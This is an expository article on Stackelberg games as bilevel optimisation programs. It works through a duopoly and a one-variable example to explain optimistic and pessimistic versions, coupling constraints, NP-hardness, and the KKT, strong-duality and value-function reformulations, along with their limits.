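# Stackelberg games as bilevel programs and mathematical programs with equilibrium constraints

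## What is a Stackelberg game, and why is it an optimisation problem inside another?

A Stackelberg game is a model of two players who decide one after the other. The leader moves first and cannot take the move back. The follower sees the leader's decision and then acts in their own interest. The leader anticipates this response when choosing. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described markets of this kind in 1934, and the model is now used for quite different situations. For example, a highway agency sets tolls, and drivers then pick their cheapest route. Similarly, police close some smuggling routes, and the smugglers send as much as they can along the rest. Both examples come from the textbook *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization* (Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, 2026).

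Finding the leader's best decision means solving an optimisation problem that has a second optimisation problem among its constraints, because the follower's response must itself be optimal. Such a problem is called a bilevel program.

### Two firms choosing quantities

The simplest example is von Stackelberg's own, in which two firms sell the same product. The leader produces q1 units, the follower sees q1 and produces q2 units, and the market price is a − q1 − q2. Each unit costs c to make.

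The calculation works backwards from the follower's choice. For a given q1, the follower's profit is (a − c − q1 − q2)q2. Setting its derivative with respect to q2 to zero gives the follower's best response, q2 = (a − c − q1)/2. The leader can substitute this formula into its own profit, which becomes q1(a − c − q1)/2 and depends only on q1. This profit is greatest at q1 = (a − c)/2, and the follower responds with q2 = (a − c)/4.

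If a − c = 12, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 and earns 9. If the firms chose at the same time, neither seeing the other's quantity, each would make 4 units and earn 16. Moving first here gains the leader 2 and costs the follower 7.

The leader's advantage depends on commitment. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by cutting its output from 6 units to 4.5. A follower who expected that cut would produce more than 3 units. The follower must also observe q1, since otherwise the game is simultaneous.

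### The general program

Write x for the leader's decision and y for the follower's; both may be long lists of numbers. The best-response set S(x) contains every decision that is optimal for the follower once x is fixed:

S(x) = all y in Y that minimise f(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≥ 0.

The bilevel program is then:

minimise F(x, y) over x in X and y, subject to G(x, y) ≥ 0 and y ∈ S(x).

F and G are the leader's objective and constraints, and f and g are the follower's. The sets X and Y can restrict some of the variables to whole numbers. A player who maximises fits the same form once the sign of the objective is changed. The follower treats x as fixed, but the leader cannot treat y as fixed, because changing x changes the set S(x).

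In the duopoly, S(q1) contains a single quantity given by a simple formula, and substituting that formula into the leader's problem removes the inner problem. Problems with many variables and constraints usually have no such formula, so one needs another way to express y ∈ S(x), for instance through the follower's optimality conditions.

A correctly written program may still have no optimal solution if the follower has no alternative. In the toll problem, a driver with no toll-free route to the destination must pay whatever the agency charges, so revenue has no upper limit. Beck and colleagues therefore assume that every driver has a toll-free route.

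### Ties: the optimistic and pessimistic versions

Sometimes S(x) holds several decisions. The follower is indifferent among them, but the leader may not be. The program above lets the minimisation run over y as well as x, so it silently picks the response that the leader likes best. This is the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version the follower breaks ties against the leader, who then has to solve:

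minimise, over x in X, the largest value of F(x, y) among y ∈ S(x), subject to G(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y ∈ S(x).

S(x) must also be nonempty. Otherwise the leader could choose an x to which no optimal response exists, and the maximum over an empty set counts as minus infinity, the best possible value when minimising. Wang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization*, calls the two versions strong and weak.

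In an example that Beck and colleagues take from earlier work, the choice between the optimistic and pessimistic rules determines whether the problem has an optimal solution. The leader minimises x² + y, and the follower minimises −xy with y between 0 and 1. The follower picks y = 1 if x is positive and y = 0 if x is negative, while at x = 0 every allowed y is equally good. Under the optimistic rule, the leader plays x = 0, gets y = 0, and reaches the value 0. Under the pessimistic rule, x = 0 gives y = 1 and the value 1. A negative x gives the value x², which can be made as close to 0 as desired but never equals 0, so the pessimistic problem has no optimal solution. The two versions coincide when the follower's optimal response is unique for every x.

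Zeng showed in 2020 that a pessimistic problem can be turned into an optimistic one with the same optimal x. In the new problem, the leader chooses x and also names a decision ȳ that the follower could take. An adversary then picks the worst y for the leader among all those that are at least as good for the follower as ȳ. The leader does best by naming a ȳ that is optimal for the follower, because the adversary can then choose only from S(x), the follower's optimal decisions. *On Coupling Constraints in Pessimistic Linear Bilevel Optimization* (2025) extends this result to problems where the leader's constraints involve y. Researchers long considered the pessimistic version harder, and Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, still describe it as effectively a three-level task.

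### A one-variable example

The following example, which rescales one in Beck and colleagues, will return throughout. The leader picks x between 0 and 1 and wants y to be small. The follower picks y and wants it to be large, subject to

y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1 + 2x and y ≤ 3 − 2x.

The points that satisfy all the constraints form a house-shaped pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 2) and (0, 1).

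If we keep all the constraints but drop the requirement that the follower optimises, we get the high-point relaxation. (The name comes from an early example whose solution happened to lie high up in the drawing; Beck and colleagues prefer "single-level relaxation".) Its optimal value is 0, attained at every point on the floor. But the follower wants a large y and so goes up to the roof, which means S(x) consists of the single number min(1 + 2x, 3 − 2x). The leader can only choose among points on the roof, and the lowest of these are the two eaves, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true optimum is therefore 1, at x = 0 or x = 1.

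Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* that the relaxation always gives a lower bound on the leader's optimal cost, and any point that respects the follower's choice gives an upper bound. The lower bound can be very poor. If the walls were 100 units high instead of one, the relaxation would still give 0 while the true optimum would be 100.

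The leader's problem is difficult because the roof is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The house is convex, but the midpoint of the roof's two eaves, (0.5, 1), lies inside the house, well below the ridge. A minimisation problem is convex if its feasible set is convex and its objective never rises above the straight line joining any two points on its graph. In such a problem, a feasible point that no small step can improve is optimal overall, but this can fail on the roof. If the leader wanted a small y but mildly preferred a large x, a search that started at x = 0 and took only small improving steps would stay there, although x = 1 would be better.

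Yet each player's problem, taken alone, is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear. Each constraint in a linear program has a dual variable, which measures the rate at which the optimal value improves as the constraint is loosened slightly. At x = 0.2, the follower faces ceilings of 1.4 and 2.6 and stops at 1.4. The first ceiling has a dual variable of 1. The second has a dual variable of 0 because the follower does not reach it, so raising it would not improve the optimal value.

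The dual variables solve another linear program, the dual problem. In the example, this means choosing weights λ1, λ2 ≥ 0 that add up to at least 1 and minimise λ1(1 + 2x) + λ2(3 − 2x). For any weights that meet these constraints, the weighted sum is an upper limit on y (weak duality). With the best weights, the follower can reach that limit (strong duality). *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Schmidt and Beck, 2021) states both theorems for general linear programs. They matter for bilevel programs because a feasible y that equals the weighted sum for some feasible weights must be optimal, which can be checked without searching the follower's other options.

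### Constraints that involve both players

A coupling constraint is a constraint in the leader's problem that involves the follower's variable. The follower optimises without regard to it, so the leader must avoid every x for which the follower's response would violate it.

If we add the leader constraint y ≤ 1.5 to the example, the feasible set splits into two disconnected pieces, because the roof is at or below 1.5 only for x ≤ 0.25 and x ≥ 0.75. The optimum is still 1, at the two eaves. If the constraint is y ≤ 0.5 instead, there are no feasible points, because the roof is never lower than 1. The high-point relaxation still has value 0, so it does not show that the problem is infeasible.

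If the constraint y ≤ 1.5 belongs to the follower instead, the follower's response is min(1 + 2x, 3 − 2x, 1.5). The graph of this response has a flat top, every x between 0 and 1 is allowed again, and the feasible set is connected. The leader's minimum is still 1, but a leader who wanted x as close to 0.5 as possible could now choose 0.5 itself, rather than having to settle for 0.25 or 0.75. Moving the constraint y ≤ 0.5 to the follower has a larger effect. The follower then answers 0.5 to every x, so a problem that was infeasible when the leader held the constraint becomes one in which every x is optimal, with value 0.5.

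The effect persists even when the leader and follower have the same objective. Suppose the leader also wants to maximise y, and y ≤ 1.5 remains the leader's constraint. The high-point relaxation reaches y = 1.5 at every x from 0.25 to 0.75. The game reaches it only at the two endpoints, because at any x between them the follower chooses a y above 1.5, which violates the leader's constraint.

Even a constraint that looks redundant can change the solution of a bilevel program. Schmidt (2026), in lecture slides also titled *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, gives an example where the leader minimises x subject to x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.5x + 1, while the follower minimises y subject to y ≥ 2x − 2 and y ≥ 0.5. The optimum is x = 2, y = 2. Tightening the follower's bound from 0.5 to 1 changes this optimum, even though the leader's constraints already imply y ≥ 1 and the high-point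 relaxation stays the same. At x = 0 the follower now chooses y = 1 instead of 0.5, which satisfies the leader's constraint, so the optimum moves to x = 0, y = 1. Solvers for ordinary problems routinely tighten bounds in this way, but doing so in a bilevel program can give a wrong answer.

Pujara and Sinha note that authors often avoid coupling constraints, partly because when S(x) has several members, such a constraint may allow some and exclude others. The geometry is also simpler without coupling constraints. Benson proved in 1989 that the feasible set of a linear bilevel program, where both players have linear objectives and constraints, is always connected if there are no coupling constraints.

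### How hard the problem is

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Linear bilevel programs are NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for them would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, which is an open question. Linear bilevel programs are also strongly NP-hard, meaning that they remain NP-hard even when all the numbers in the input are small. Checking whether a given point is locally optimal is NP-hard too.

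The example shows why bilevel programs can be NP-hard. Suppose the leader must satisfy y ≤ 1. The follower's response meets this constraint only at the endpoints, so x must be exactly 0 or 1. The constraint therefore turns a continuous variable into a yes-or-no choice, and having many such choices is a common source of NP-hardness. Audet and colleagues described this technique in 1997.

The trick does not need coupling constraints, though they are convenient. Marcotte and Savard's 2005 proof, which Beck and colleagues reproduce, starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or not-B or C". The leader picks a number xi between 0 and 1 for each statement, subject to one linear inequality per condition, which for this example is xA + (1 − xB) + xC ≥ 1. The follower then picks yi ≥ 0 for each statement, no larger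 than xi or 1 − xi, to maximise the sum of the yi, while the leader minimises the same sum. The follower's best yi is the smaller of xi and 1 − xi, which is zero only if xi is 0 or 1. So the leader can bring the sum down to zero exactly when some true-or-false assignment meets all the conditions. The leader's constraints involve x alone, so none of them is a coupling constraint. *On Coupling Constraints in Linear Bilevel Optimization* (2024) concludes that coupling constraints change the geometry of these problems but not their complexity class. The argument also uses Buchheim's 2023 result that linear bilevel programs with coupling constraints still belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

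### Early history

Von Stackelberg's 1934 book studied leadership in markets. Bracken and McGill first wrote down the general program in 1973, for the military problem of finding the cheapest mix of weapons. In 1977 Candler and Norton noticed that the feasible set can be nonconvex and disconnected even with continuous variables and linear functions, as in the example with y ≤ 1.5. They proposed a method that searches through candidate solutions one by one, and expected others to find faster methods. In 1996 Luo, Pang and Ralph published a monograph on a wider class, mathematical programs with equilibrium constraints (MPECs). The inner condition in an MPEC can be any equilibrium that depends on x, not only a single follower's optimum. Wang's examples include traffic flows, market-clearing prices and the forces between bodies in contact. A bilevel program is a special case of an MPEC if the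 follower's problem is convex and smooth and meets a regularity condition.

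## How can the follower's best response be written as ordinary constraints?

Ordinary optimisation software works with equations and inequalities, so it cannot handle the condition y ∈ S(x) directly. The usual remedy is to replace the condition with equations and inequalities that hold exactly when y is optimal for the follower, which gives a single-level program. If the follower solves a linear program, there are three standard ways to do this.

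Write the linear follower's problem as

minimise d·y subject to Cx + Dy ≥ b.

Here d contains the coefficients of the follower's variables in the objective the follower minimizes, C and D contain the coefficients of the follower's ℓ constraints, and b contains their right-hand sides. A constraint's slack is its left side minus its right side.

In the house-shaped example, the follower maximises y, which is the same as minimising −y. The two sides of the roof have slacks 1 + 2x − y and 3 − 2x − y. We can leave out the follower's third constraint, y ≥ 0, because the roof is never lower than 1, so the floor never affects the follower's choice. Leaving it out changes only the dual problem, where the weights λ1 and λ2 must add up to exactly 1 instead of at least 1.

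### The KKT form

The first method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Each of the follower's constraints receives a dual variable λi, and the conditions fall into three groups:

- Primal feasibility: Cx + Dy ≥ b.
- Dual feasibility: Dᵀλ = d and λ ≥ 0.
- Complementarity: λi times the slack of constraint i is zero, for every i.

The Lagrangian is the follower's objective minus the slacks weighted by λ, d·y − λ·(Cx + Dy − b). Setting its derivative with respect to y to zero gives Dᵀλ = d.

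These conditions make y optimal. Let y′ be any other feasible decision for the follower. Dual feasibility gives d·y′ = λ·Dy′, which is at least λ·(b − Cx) because y′ is feasible and λ is nonnegative. By complementarity, λ·(b − Cx) equals λ·Dy, which is d·y. So d·y′ is at least d·y. Conversely, by strong duality, every optimal y has some λ that satisfies all three groups of conditions.

The single-level program therefore minimises F(x, y) over x, y and λ, subject to the leader's constraints and the three groups above. It is a mathematical program with complementarity constraints (MPCC). Fortuny-Amat and McCarl proposed this form in 1981, and Beck and colleagues say that single-level rewriting has been the most common approach in practice since then. Minimising over y and λ as well as x breaks ties among the follower's best responses in the leader's favour, so this is the optimistic version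 of the game.

For the house, the program is:

minimise y over x, y, λ1 and λ2, subject to

0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 + 2x, y ≤ 3 − 2x,

λ1 + λ2 = 1, λ1 ≥ 0, λ2 ≥ 0,

λ1(1 + 2x − y) = 0 and λ2(3 − 2x − y) = 0.

All of these constraints are linear except the last two. A complementarity pair is often written as 0 ≤ λi ⊥ si ≥ 0, where si is the slack. This means that both quantities are nonnegative and at least one is zero.

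### The strong-duality form

The second method compares the follower's cost with the value of the dual problem, which is

maximise (b − Cx)·λ subject to Dᵀλ = d and λ ≥ 0.

Weak duality makes d·y at least (b − Cx)·λ, and strong duality makes the two equal at the optimum. It is therefore enough to keep primal and dual feasibility and add one inequality:

d·y ≤ (b − Cx)·λ.

This inequality replaces all ℓ complementarity conditions. The two forms are equivalent because the duality gap, d·y − (b − Cx)·λ, equals the sum of the complementarity products. None of these products can be negative, so their sum is zero only if each is zero. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) includes the lemma that the KKT conditions hold for y and λ exactly when y solves the follower's problem and λ solves its dual.

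In the example, the inequality becomes

y ≥ λ1(1 + 2x) + λ2(3 − 2x).

Expanding the right side gives λ1 + 3λ2 + 2xλ1 − 2xλ2. The only nonlinear terms multiply the leader's x by a dual variable. The follower treats x as fixed, so the follower's dual problem is linear. For the leader, x and λ are both variables, and their product makes the single-level program nonconvex. The KKT form also has these products, plus products of λ and y.

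*A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) compares the two forms on robust problems in which a decision must withstand the worst case from a set of possible data, and the decision itself changes that set. The two programs are identical except that one contains the strong-duality inequality and the other contains the complementarity conditions. The classic reformulation of a robust problem uses only the dual variables. The strong-duality program is similar but adds the follower's variables y and the strong-duality inequality.

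In the house example, the leader wants y to be small and the follower wants it to be large. Because their interests are exactly opposed, the leader can replace y with the dual variables and minimise λ1(1 + 2x) + λ2(3 − 2x) over x and the weights λ1 and λ2. For each x, the best weights give the height of the roof, and the minimum over x is 1, as before. If the leader instead minimised y − 0.1x, its payoff would also depend directly on x, so −0.1x would have to be added to this expression. If the objective depends on y in a different way, the program must generally include y and the strong-duality inequality again.

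The leader's decision can also enter the follower's objective instead of the constraints, as in the toll problem. Suppose that a driver can take a toll road, where the journey costs 2 in time and x in tolls, or a free road, where it costs 10 in time. With y1 and y2 as the shares of traffic on the two roads, the driver minimises (2 + x)y1 + 10y2 subject to y1 + y2 = 1 and y1, y2 ≥ 0. The dual problem maximises a single number λ subject to λ ≤ 2 + x and λ ≤ 10. The strong-duality inequality is

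(2 + x)y1 + 10y2 ≤ λ.

The product xy1 in this inequality is also the agency's revenue, as Kleinert and colleagues note for pricing problems in general. Since the inequality must hold with equality, the revenue equals the linear expression λ − 2y1 − 10y2. It cannot exceed 10 − 2 = 8, and a toll of 8 reaches this limit if the driver, who is then indifferent between the roads, takes the toll road. The nonlinear inequality must still stay in the program, because without it the program would allow a toll of 9 with y1 = 1, even though the driver would take the free road at that toll.

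### The value-function form

The third method needs no dual variables. The value function φ(x) is the follower's best attainable objective value once x is fixed. A decision y that satisfies the follower's constraints is optimal exactly when

f(x, y) ≤ φ(x).

No feasible y can do better than φ(x), so the inequality can hold only with equality. For a follower who maximises, φ(x) is the largest attainable value and the inequality is reversed. In the example, φ(x) = min(1 + 2x, 3 − 2x), and the program is:

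minimise y over x and y, subject to

0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 + 2x, y ≤ 3 − 2x and y ≥ min(1 + 2x, 3 − 2x).

The follower's constraints must stay in the program. Without the two upper limits on y, the point x = 0.2, y = 5 would pass the test, although the follower cannot choose a y above 1.4.

This form is simple here because φ has a formula. Usually it has none, and computing φ(x) for even one x means solving the follower's problem. The function also tends to have kinks, as at x = 0.5, where the lower ceiling changes from one side of the roof to the other. The form's advantage is that it is fully equivalent to the bilevel program even if the follower's problem is not convex. Dempe, in *Transformation of Bilevel Optimization Problems into Single-Level Ones*, credits Outrata with showing the equivalence in 1990.

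### Checking that the three forms agree

All three forms of the example allow exactly the same pairs (x, y), namely the points on the roof.

In the KKT form, λ1 and λ2 add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. The corresponding slack is then zero, which puts y at one of the two ceilings. Since y can't exceed either ceiling, it must equal the lower one. In the strong-duality form, y must be at least a weighted average of the two ceilings. That average is never below the lower ceiling, and y can't exceed the lower ceiling, so the two are again equal. The value-function form imposes this condition directly. Conversely, for any point on the roof, putting all the weight on the lower ceiling satisfies the first two forms.

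At x = 0.2, the ceilings are 1.4 and 2.6. The follower's choice y = 1.4 passes all three tests with λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0. The floor point y = 0, which solves the high-point relaxation, fails all three. Both slacks are positive there, so complementarity would force both weights to zero, but the weights must add up to 1. The strong-duality form would require 0 ≥ 1.4λ1 + 2.6λ2, but that sum is at least 1.4. The value-function form would require 0 ≥ 1.4.

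The weights λ matter as well as y. With equal weights of 0.5, the strong-duality form would require y ≥ 2 at x = 0.2, which would exclude even the correct answer, y = 1.4. A pair (x, y) is acceptable if the constraints hold for some choice of weights, and the program can find such weights because λ is among its variables.

At the ridge, where x = 0.5 and y = 2, any nonnegative weights that add up to 1 work. A single point of the game therefore corresponds to a line segment in the KKT and strong-duality forms. This does not affect the best overall solution, but it can create local solutions that are not local solutions of the original game.

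### Followers with curved objectives or constraints

The same ideas extend to a follower whose problem is convex but not linear. Suppose that f(x, y) is smooth and convex in y, and that each constraint gi(x, y) ≥ 0 uses a smooth function that is concave in y, meaning that −gi is convex. The Lagrangian is now

L(x, y, λ) = f(x, y) − λ1g1(x, y) − … − λℓgℓ(x, y).

The KKT form consists of g(x, y) ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, λᵢgᵢ(x, y) = 0 for every i, and the stationarity equation ∂L/∂y = 0, which replaces Dᵀλ = d. Since L is convex in y, a stationary y minimises it. Any other feasible y′ then satisfies f(x, y′) ≥ L(x, y′, λ) ≥ L(x, y, λ) = f(x, y), so y is optimal. The converse, that every optimal y has dual variables λ satisfying these conditions, also requires a regularity condition on the follower's constraints.

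The duopoly gives a concrete case. With a − c = 12, the follower minimises q2² − (12 − q1)q2 subject to q2 ≥ 0. Stationarity requires

2q2 − (12 − q1) − λ = 0.

If q2 is positive, complementarity gives λ = 0, and the follower makes (12 − q1)/2 units. If q2 is zero, then λ = q1 − 12, which is nonnegative only if the leader makes at least 12 units. The best response is therefore the larger of 0 and (12 − q1)/2. Salas derives the same rule for a general price slope. The earlier formula omitted the case q2 = 0. That omission does not affect the leader's optimum, because a leader who makes 12 or more units cannot earn a profit.

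For the strong-duality form, one first finds the smallest value of L over all y, ignoring the follower's constraints. This gives a function of x and λ that is never above the follower's optimal cost, and the form requires f(x, y) to be no greater than it. In the duopoly, the smallest value is −(12 − q1 + λ)²/4, and the requirement rearranges to

(q2 − (12 − q1 + λ)/2)² + λq2 ≤ 0.

Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero. The first gives stationarity and the second gives complementarity, so one inequality contains both conditions.

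Dempe describes an alternative, based on Wolfe's dual problem, for cases where the smallest value of L over the follower's variables has no formula. The program includes a second copy z of these variables, requires L to be stationary at z, and imposes f(x, y) ≤ L(x, z, λ). By convexity, a stationary z minimizes L, so the program can find the smallest value without a formula.

Curvature can also make the stationarity equation nonconvex, as Pujara and Sinha point out. Suppose a follower maximises y subject to y² ≤ x, for positive x. The follower's problem is convex, and its solution is y = √x. But the stationarity equation is 2λy = 1, and its solutions form a curve in λ and y. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) identifies a similar difficulty when the leader's variables multiply the follower's variables or dual variables in the feasibility equations. It provides modelling rules under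 which software can turn the KKT form into a smooth program for standard nonlinear solvers, although the program generally remains nonconvex.

The value-function form of the duopoly is also easy to write down, since φ(q1) = −(12 − q1)²/4 when q1 is at most 12. When φ has no formula, some algorithms listed in *Limiting Stationarity of Regularized Gap-Function Reformulations for Bilevel Optimization with Unbounded Multipliers* (2026) approximate it with a finite number of gradient steps on the follower's problem.

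Stopping the algorithm early can make the leader overestimate its profit. Suppose the leader makes 6 units, so the follower's optimum is 3. If the algorithm starts from q2 = 0 and moves against the gradient with step size 1/4, its first three steps reach 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Using the cost at 2.625 in place of φ(6) would allow every q2 from 2.625 to 3.375. An optimistic leader would then expect the follower to make only 2.625 units, and would expect a profit of 20.25 instead of the true 18. More steps shrink this error.

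### Substituting a unique response

If the follower has exactly one optimal response y(x) to every x, the leader's program can use that response directly:

minimise F(x, y(x)) over x in X, subject to G(x, y(x)) ≥ 0.

Wang calls this the implicit form, and it is the method used to solve the duopoly. The follower has at most one optimal response if its feasible set is convex and f is strictly convex in y, meaning that between any two points on its graph, the graph lies strictly below the straight line joining them. The follower must also have an optimal response, which is certain if, for example, f is continuous in y and the feasible set is nonempty, closed and bounded.

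The follower's response can be unique even without strict convexity. The follower in the house has a linear objective, but its only best response is min(1 + 2x, 3 − 2x). Substituting this response into the leader's problem leaves one variable, x, and no dual variables. The response rises with slope 2 until x = 0.5 and then falls with slope −2, so it has no derivative at x = 0.5. Kim, Leyffer and Munson, in *MPEC methods for bilevel optimization problems*, describe methods that eliminate the follower's variables in this way and then apply algorithms for nonsmooth functions.

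Substitution does not remove the difficulties that coupling constraints create. It also requires a single function y(x), which does not exist if the follower is sometimes indifferent.

### Replacing complementarity with an equation

A complementarity pair consists of two inequalities and a product condition. The Fischer–Burmeister equation combines all three. For numbers a and b, it is

√(a² + b²) − (a + b) = 0.

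The equation holds exactly when a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab = 0. Moving a + b to the other side gives √(a² + b²) = a + b. A square root is never negative, so a + b ≥ 0. Squaring both sides gives a² + b² = a² + 2ab + b², so ab = 0. One of the numbers is therefore zero, and the other is nonnegative because a + b ≥ 0. The reverse direction follows by substitution.

In the KKT form, a is a dual variable and b is the slack of its constraint. The first pair in the house becomes

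√(λ1² + (1 + 2x − y)²) = λ1 + 1 + 2x − y.

At x = 0.2, y = 1.4 and λ1 = 1, the slack is zero and both sides equal 1. At the floor point y = 0 with λ1 = 1, the slack is 1.4, the left side is about 1.72 and the right side is 2.4.

The equation is equivalent to the original pair, so it does not make the problem convex. It also has no derivative when a and b are both zero. Adding a small positive number 2ε under the square root smooths it, but changes the condition from ab = 0 to ab = ε, with a and b both positive. The smoothed equation therefore only approximates the follower's optimality condition, more closely as ε approaches zero.

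An inequality can be easier for a solver than an equation. Kim and colleagues tested several formats with sequential quadratic programming, a method that repeatedly solves quadratic approximations of a problem. The most efficient format kept a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 and required the sum of the products ab over all pairs to be at most zero. Requiring the sum to equal zero was less efficient, because the sum already cannot be negative and the redundant lower limit can slow convergence.

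### How the forms compare

The table assumes a follower with m variables and ℓ inequality constraints.

| Form | Change in the number of variables | Main source of nonconvexity | What one must know about the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKT | adds ℓ dual variables | complementarity, and sometimes stationarity | derivatives of a convex problem that meets a regularity condition |
| Fischer–Burmeister | adds ℓ dual variables | nonlinear equations with kinks | the same as for KKT |
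| Strong duality | adds ℓ dual variables, plus m copied variables if Wolfe's dual is used | products of x and λ in one inequality for a linear follower with x in the constraints | a usable dual problem with no duality gap |
| Value function | adds none | the function φ | how to compute or approximate φ(x) |
| Implicit | removes the m follower variables | the function y(x) | a unique response to every x, and how to compute it |

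The KKT and strong-duality forms make the follower's optimality explicit but add variables, while the value-function form keeps the original variables but leaves the difficulty in φ. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) uses the value function to prove that solutions exist and that a relaxation is exact, and uses the KKT conditions to derive necessary conditions for a local solution.

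### Why there can be 2^ℓ pieces

In each complementarity pair, either the dual variable or the slack is zero. With ℓ pairs, there are 2^ℓ ways to choose which member of each pair to set to zero. If both players have linear constraints and the follower has a linear objective, each choice leaves only linear equations and inequalities, which define a polyhedron. The feasible set of the KKT form is then a union of at most 2^ℓ polyhedra.

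The house has two pairs and so four cases:

- Both dual variables are zero. This is impossible because they must add up to 1.
- The first slack and the second dual variable are zero. This gives the left side of the roof, from x = 0 to x = 0.5.
- The first dual variable and the second slack are zero. This gives the right side, from x = 0.5 to x = 1.
- Both slacks are zero. This gives the ridge, with any nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

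Three cases are possible, but the pairs (x, y) in one of them already belong to both of the others, so two pieces are enough to describe all the pairs. If we had kept the follower's constraint y ≥ 0, there would be eight cases, and the four with y = 0 would all be impossible. The number of pieces is therefore at most 2^ℓ and can be much smaller.

If the leader's objective is linear, one can solve the problem by solving a linear program on each piece and keeping the best result. Kleinert and colleagues explain that the pieces correspond to faces of the high-point relaxation, and that some corner of these faces is optimal if the relaxation is bounded and the game has a feasible point. In the house, the relevant faces are the two sides of the roof, and the optimal corners are the eaves. But 20 constraints give about a million cases to check, and 50 give about 10^15.

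The number of linear pieces in the follower's response can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In the proof of NP-hardness based on 3-SAT, the follower chooses each yi as the smaller of xi and 1 − xi, so yi equals xi when xi is at most 1/2 and 1 − xi otherwise. If the leader can choose every xi freely between 0 and 1, then n such variables give 2^n combinations of these cases, each with a different linear formula for the follower's response.

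If the follower's problem is nonlinear, the pieces can be curved, but they are still polyhedra when the objective is convex quadratic, the constraints are linear, and x enters the stationarity equation linearly. The duopoly has one constraint and two pieces: a sloping line where the follower produces (12 − q1)/2 units, and a flat line where the follower produces nothing. The lines meet at q1 = 12, where q2 and the constraint's dual variable are both zero.

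Such points, where both members of a pair are zero, also make local optimality hard to check. If only one member is zero, it must stay zero under any sufficiently small change, but if both are zero, either may become positive. With k such pairs, there are up to 2^k cases to examine around a single point.

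## When does the rewritten program have the same solutions as the game?

If the follower solves a linear program, the KKT form allows exactly the pairs (x, y) that the game allows. The KKT form can leave out some of these pairs if the follower's constraints are nonlinear, and it can include pairs that the follower would never choose if the follower's problem is not convex. Even when the two sets of pairs are the same, the extra variables λ can create local solutions that the game does not have.

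Dempe and Dutta (2010) answered no to the question in their title, *Is bilevel programming a special case of a mathematical program with complementarity constraints?*, even when the follower's problem is convex. Many authors had treated the two problems as equivalent, but Dempe and Dutta could not find a thorough proof even of the part of this claim that is true.

### Global solutions

Suppose that the follower's problem is convex in y for every x, and that Slater's condition holds at every x the leader may choose, meaning that some y satisfies all the follower's inequality constraints strictly. Then (x, y) is a global solution of the optimistic bilevel program exactly when (x, y, λ) is a global solution of the KKT program for some λ.

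Because the follower's problem is convex, any (x, y, λ) that satisfies the KKT conditions has y ∈ S(x). Because Slater's condition holds, every y ∈ S(x) has some λ that satisfies the KKT conditions. The two programs therefore have the same feasible pairs (x, y). They also minimise the same function, since the leader's objective F(x, y) does not depend on λ.

A global solution of the game gives a global solution of the KKT program if Slater's condition holds at the optimal x, since only that point needs a λ. For the converse, the condition must hold at every x. Otherwise the game may have a better pair at some x where no λ exists, and the KKT program would exclude it.

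Slater's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Parra and Salas (2026), in *Applicability of the MPCC approach to Zeng reformulations*, use a weaker regularity condition that holds whenever all the follower's constraints are linear, so the house example needs no further check.

### When the follower has no room to move

Two of Dempe and Dutta's examples show what can happen without Slater's condition. In the first, the follower minimises y1 subject to

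y2 ≥ y1² − x and y2 ≤ −y1².

The leader minimises x, subject to x ≥ 0. For positive x, the two parabolas enclose a lens, and the follower chooses its left tip, (−√(x/2), −x/2). At x = 0 the lens shrinks to the point (0, 0), which is the follower's only choice. The game's solution is therefore x = 0.

The KKT program has no solution. Its stationarity equations require λ1 = λ2 and 1 + 2(λ1 + λ2)y1 = 0, which together give 1 + 4λ1y1 = 0. At x = 0, y1 is also 0, so this equation becomes 1 = 0. For positive x, each dual variable equals 1/(4√(x/2)), which is 2.5 at x = 0.02 and 25 at x = 0.0002. The leader can bring x arbitrarily close to zero but not to zero itself, and the dual variables grow without limit as x shrinks. A solver would at least end up near the right answer here.

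The second example is worse because the KKT program has solutions, but they are all wrong, and the user can't tell this from the output. The follower minimises x²y subject to y² ≤ 0, and the leader minimises (x − 1)² + y². The follower can only choose y = 0, so the leader's best decision is x = 1, with cost 0. The stationarity equation is x² + 2λy = 0, which gives x = 0 when y = 0. The KKT program therefore allows only x = 0, where the cost is 1.

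Replacing y² ≤ 0 with the equation y = 0 repairs this example. Both constraints allow the same decision, but the equation is linear. Its dual variable ν can have either sign, and stationarity becomes x² = ν, which can hold at every x. The program then has the solution x = 1. So whether the program is exact depends on how the follower's constraints are written as well as on which decisions they allow.

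### Local solutions that the game does not have

Most nonlinear solvers look for local solutions, and the two problems can have different local solutions even when the constraints are linear. If the leader in the house example minimises y − 3x, the objective is 1 − x on the left side of the roof and 3 − 5x on the right. On both sides it falls as x increases, so the game's only local solution is the right eave, where x = 1, y = 1 and the objective is −2.

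At the ridge, where x = 0.5 and y = 2, the cost is 0.5. Suppose a solver of the KKT program reaches this point with the weights λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0. As long as λ1 stays near 1, complementarity keeps y on the first ceiling, 1 + 2x, and the second ceiling blocks any x above 0.5. No nearby point is better, so the ridge with these weights is a local solution of the KKT program. To reach the right side of the roof, the solver would have to change the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This change leaves x and y fixed, but the weights are also variables in the KKT program, so the two points are far apart there.

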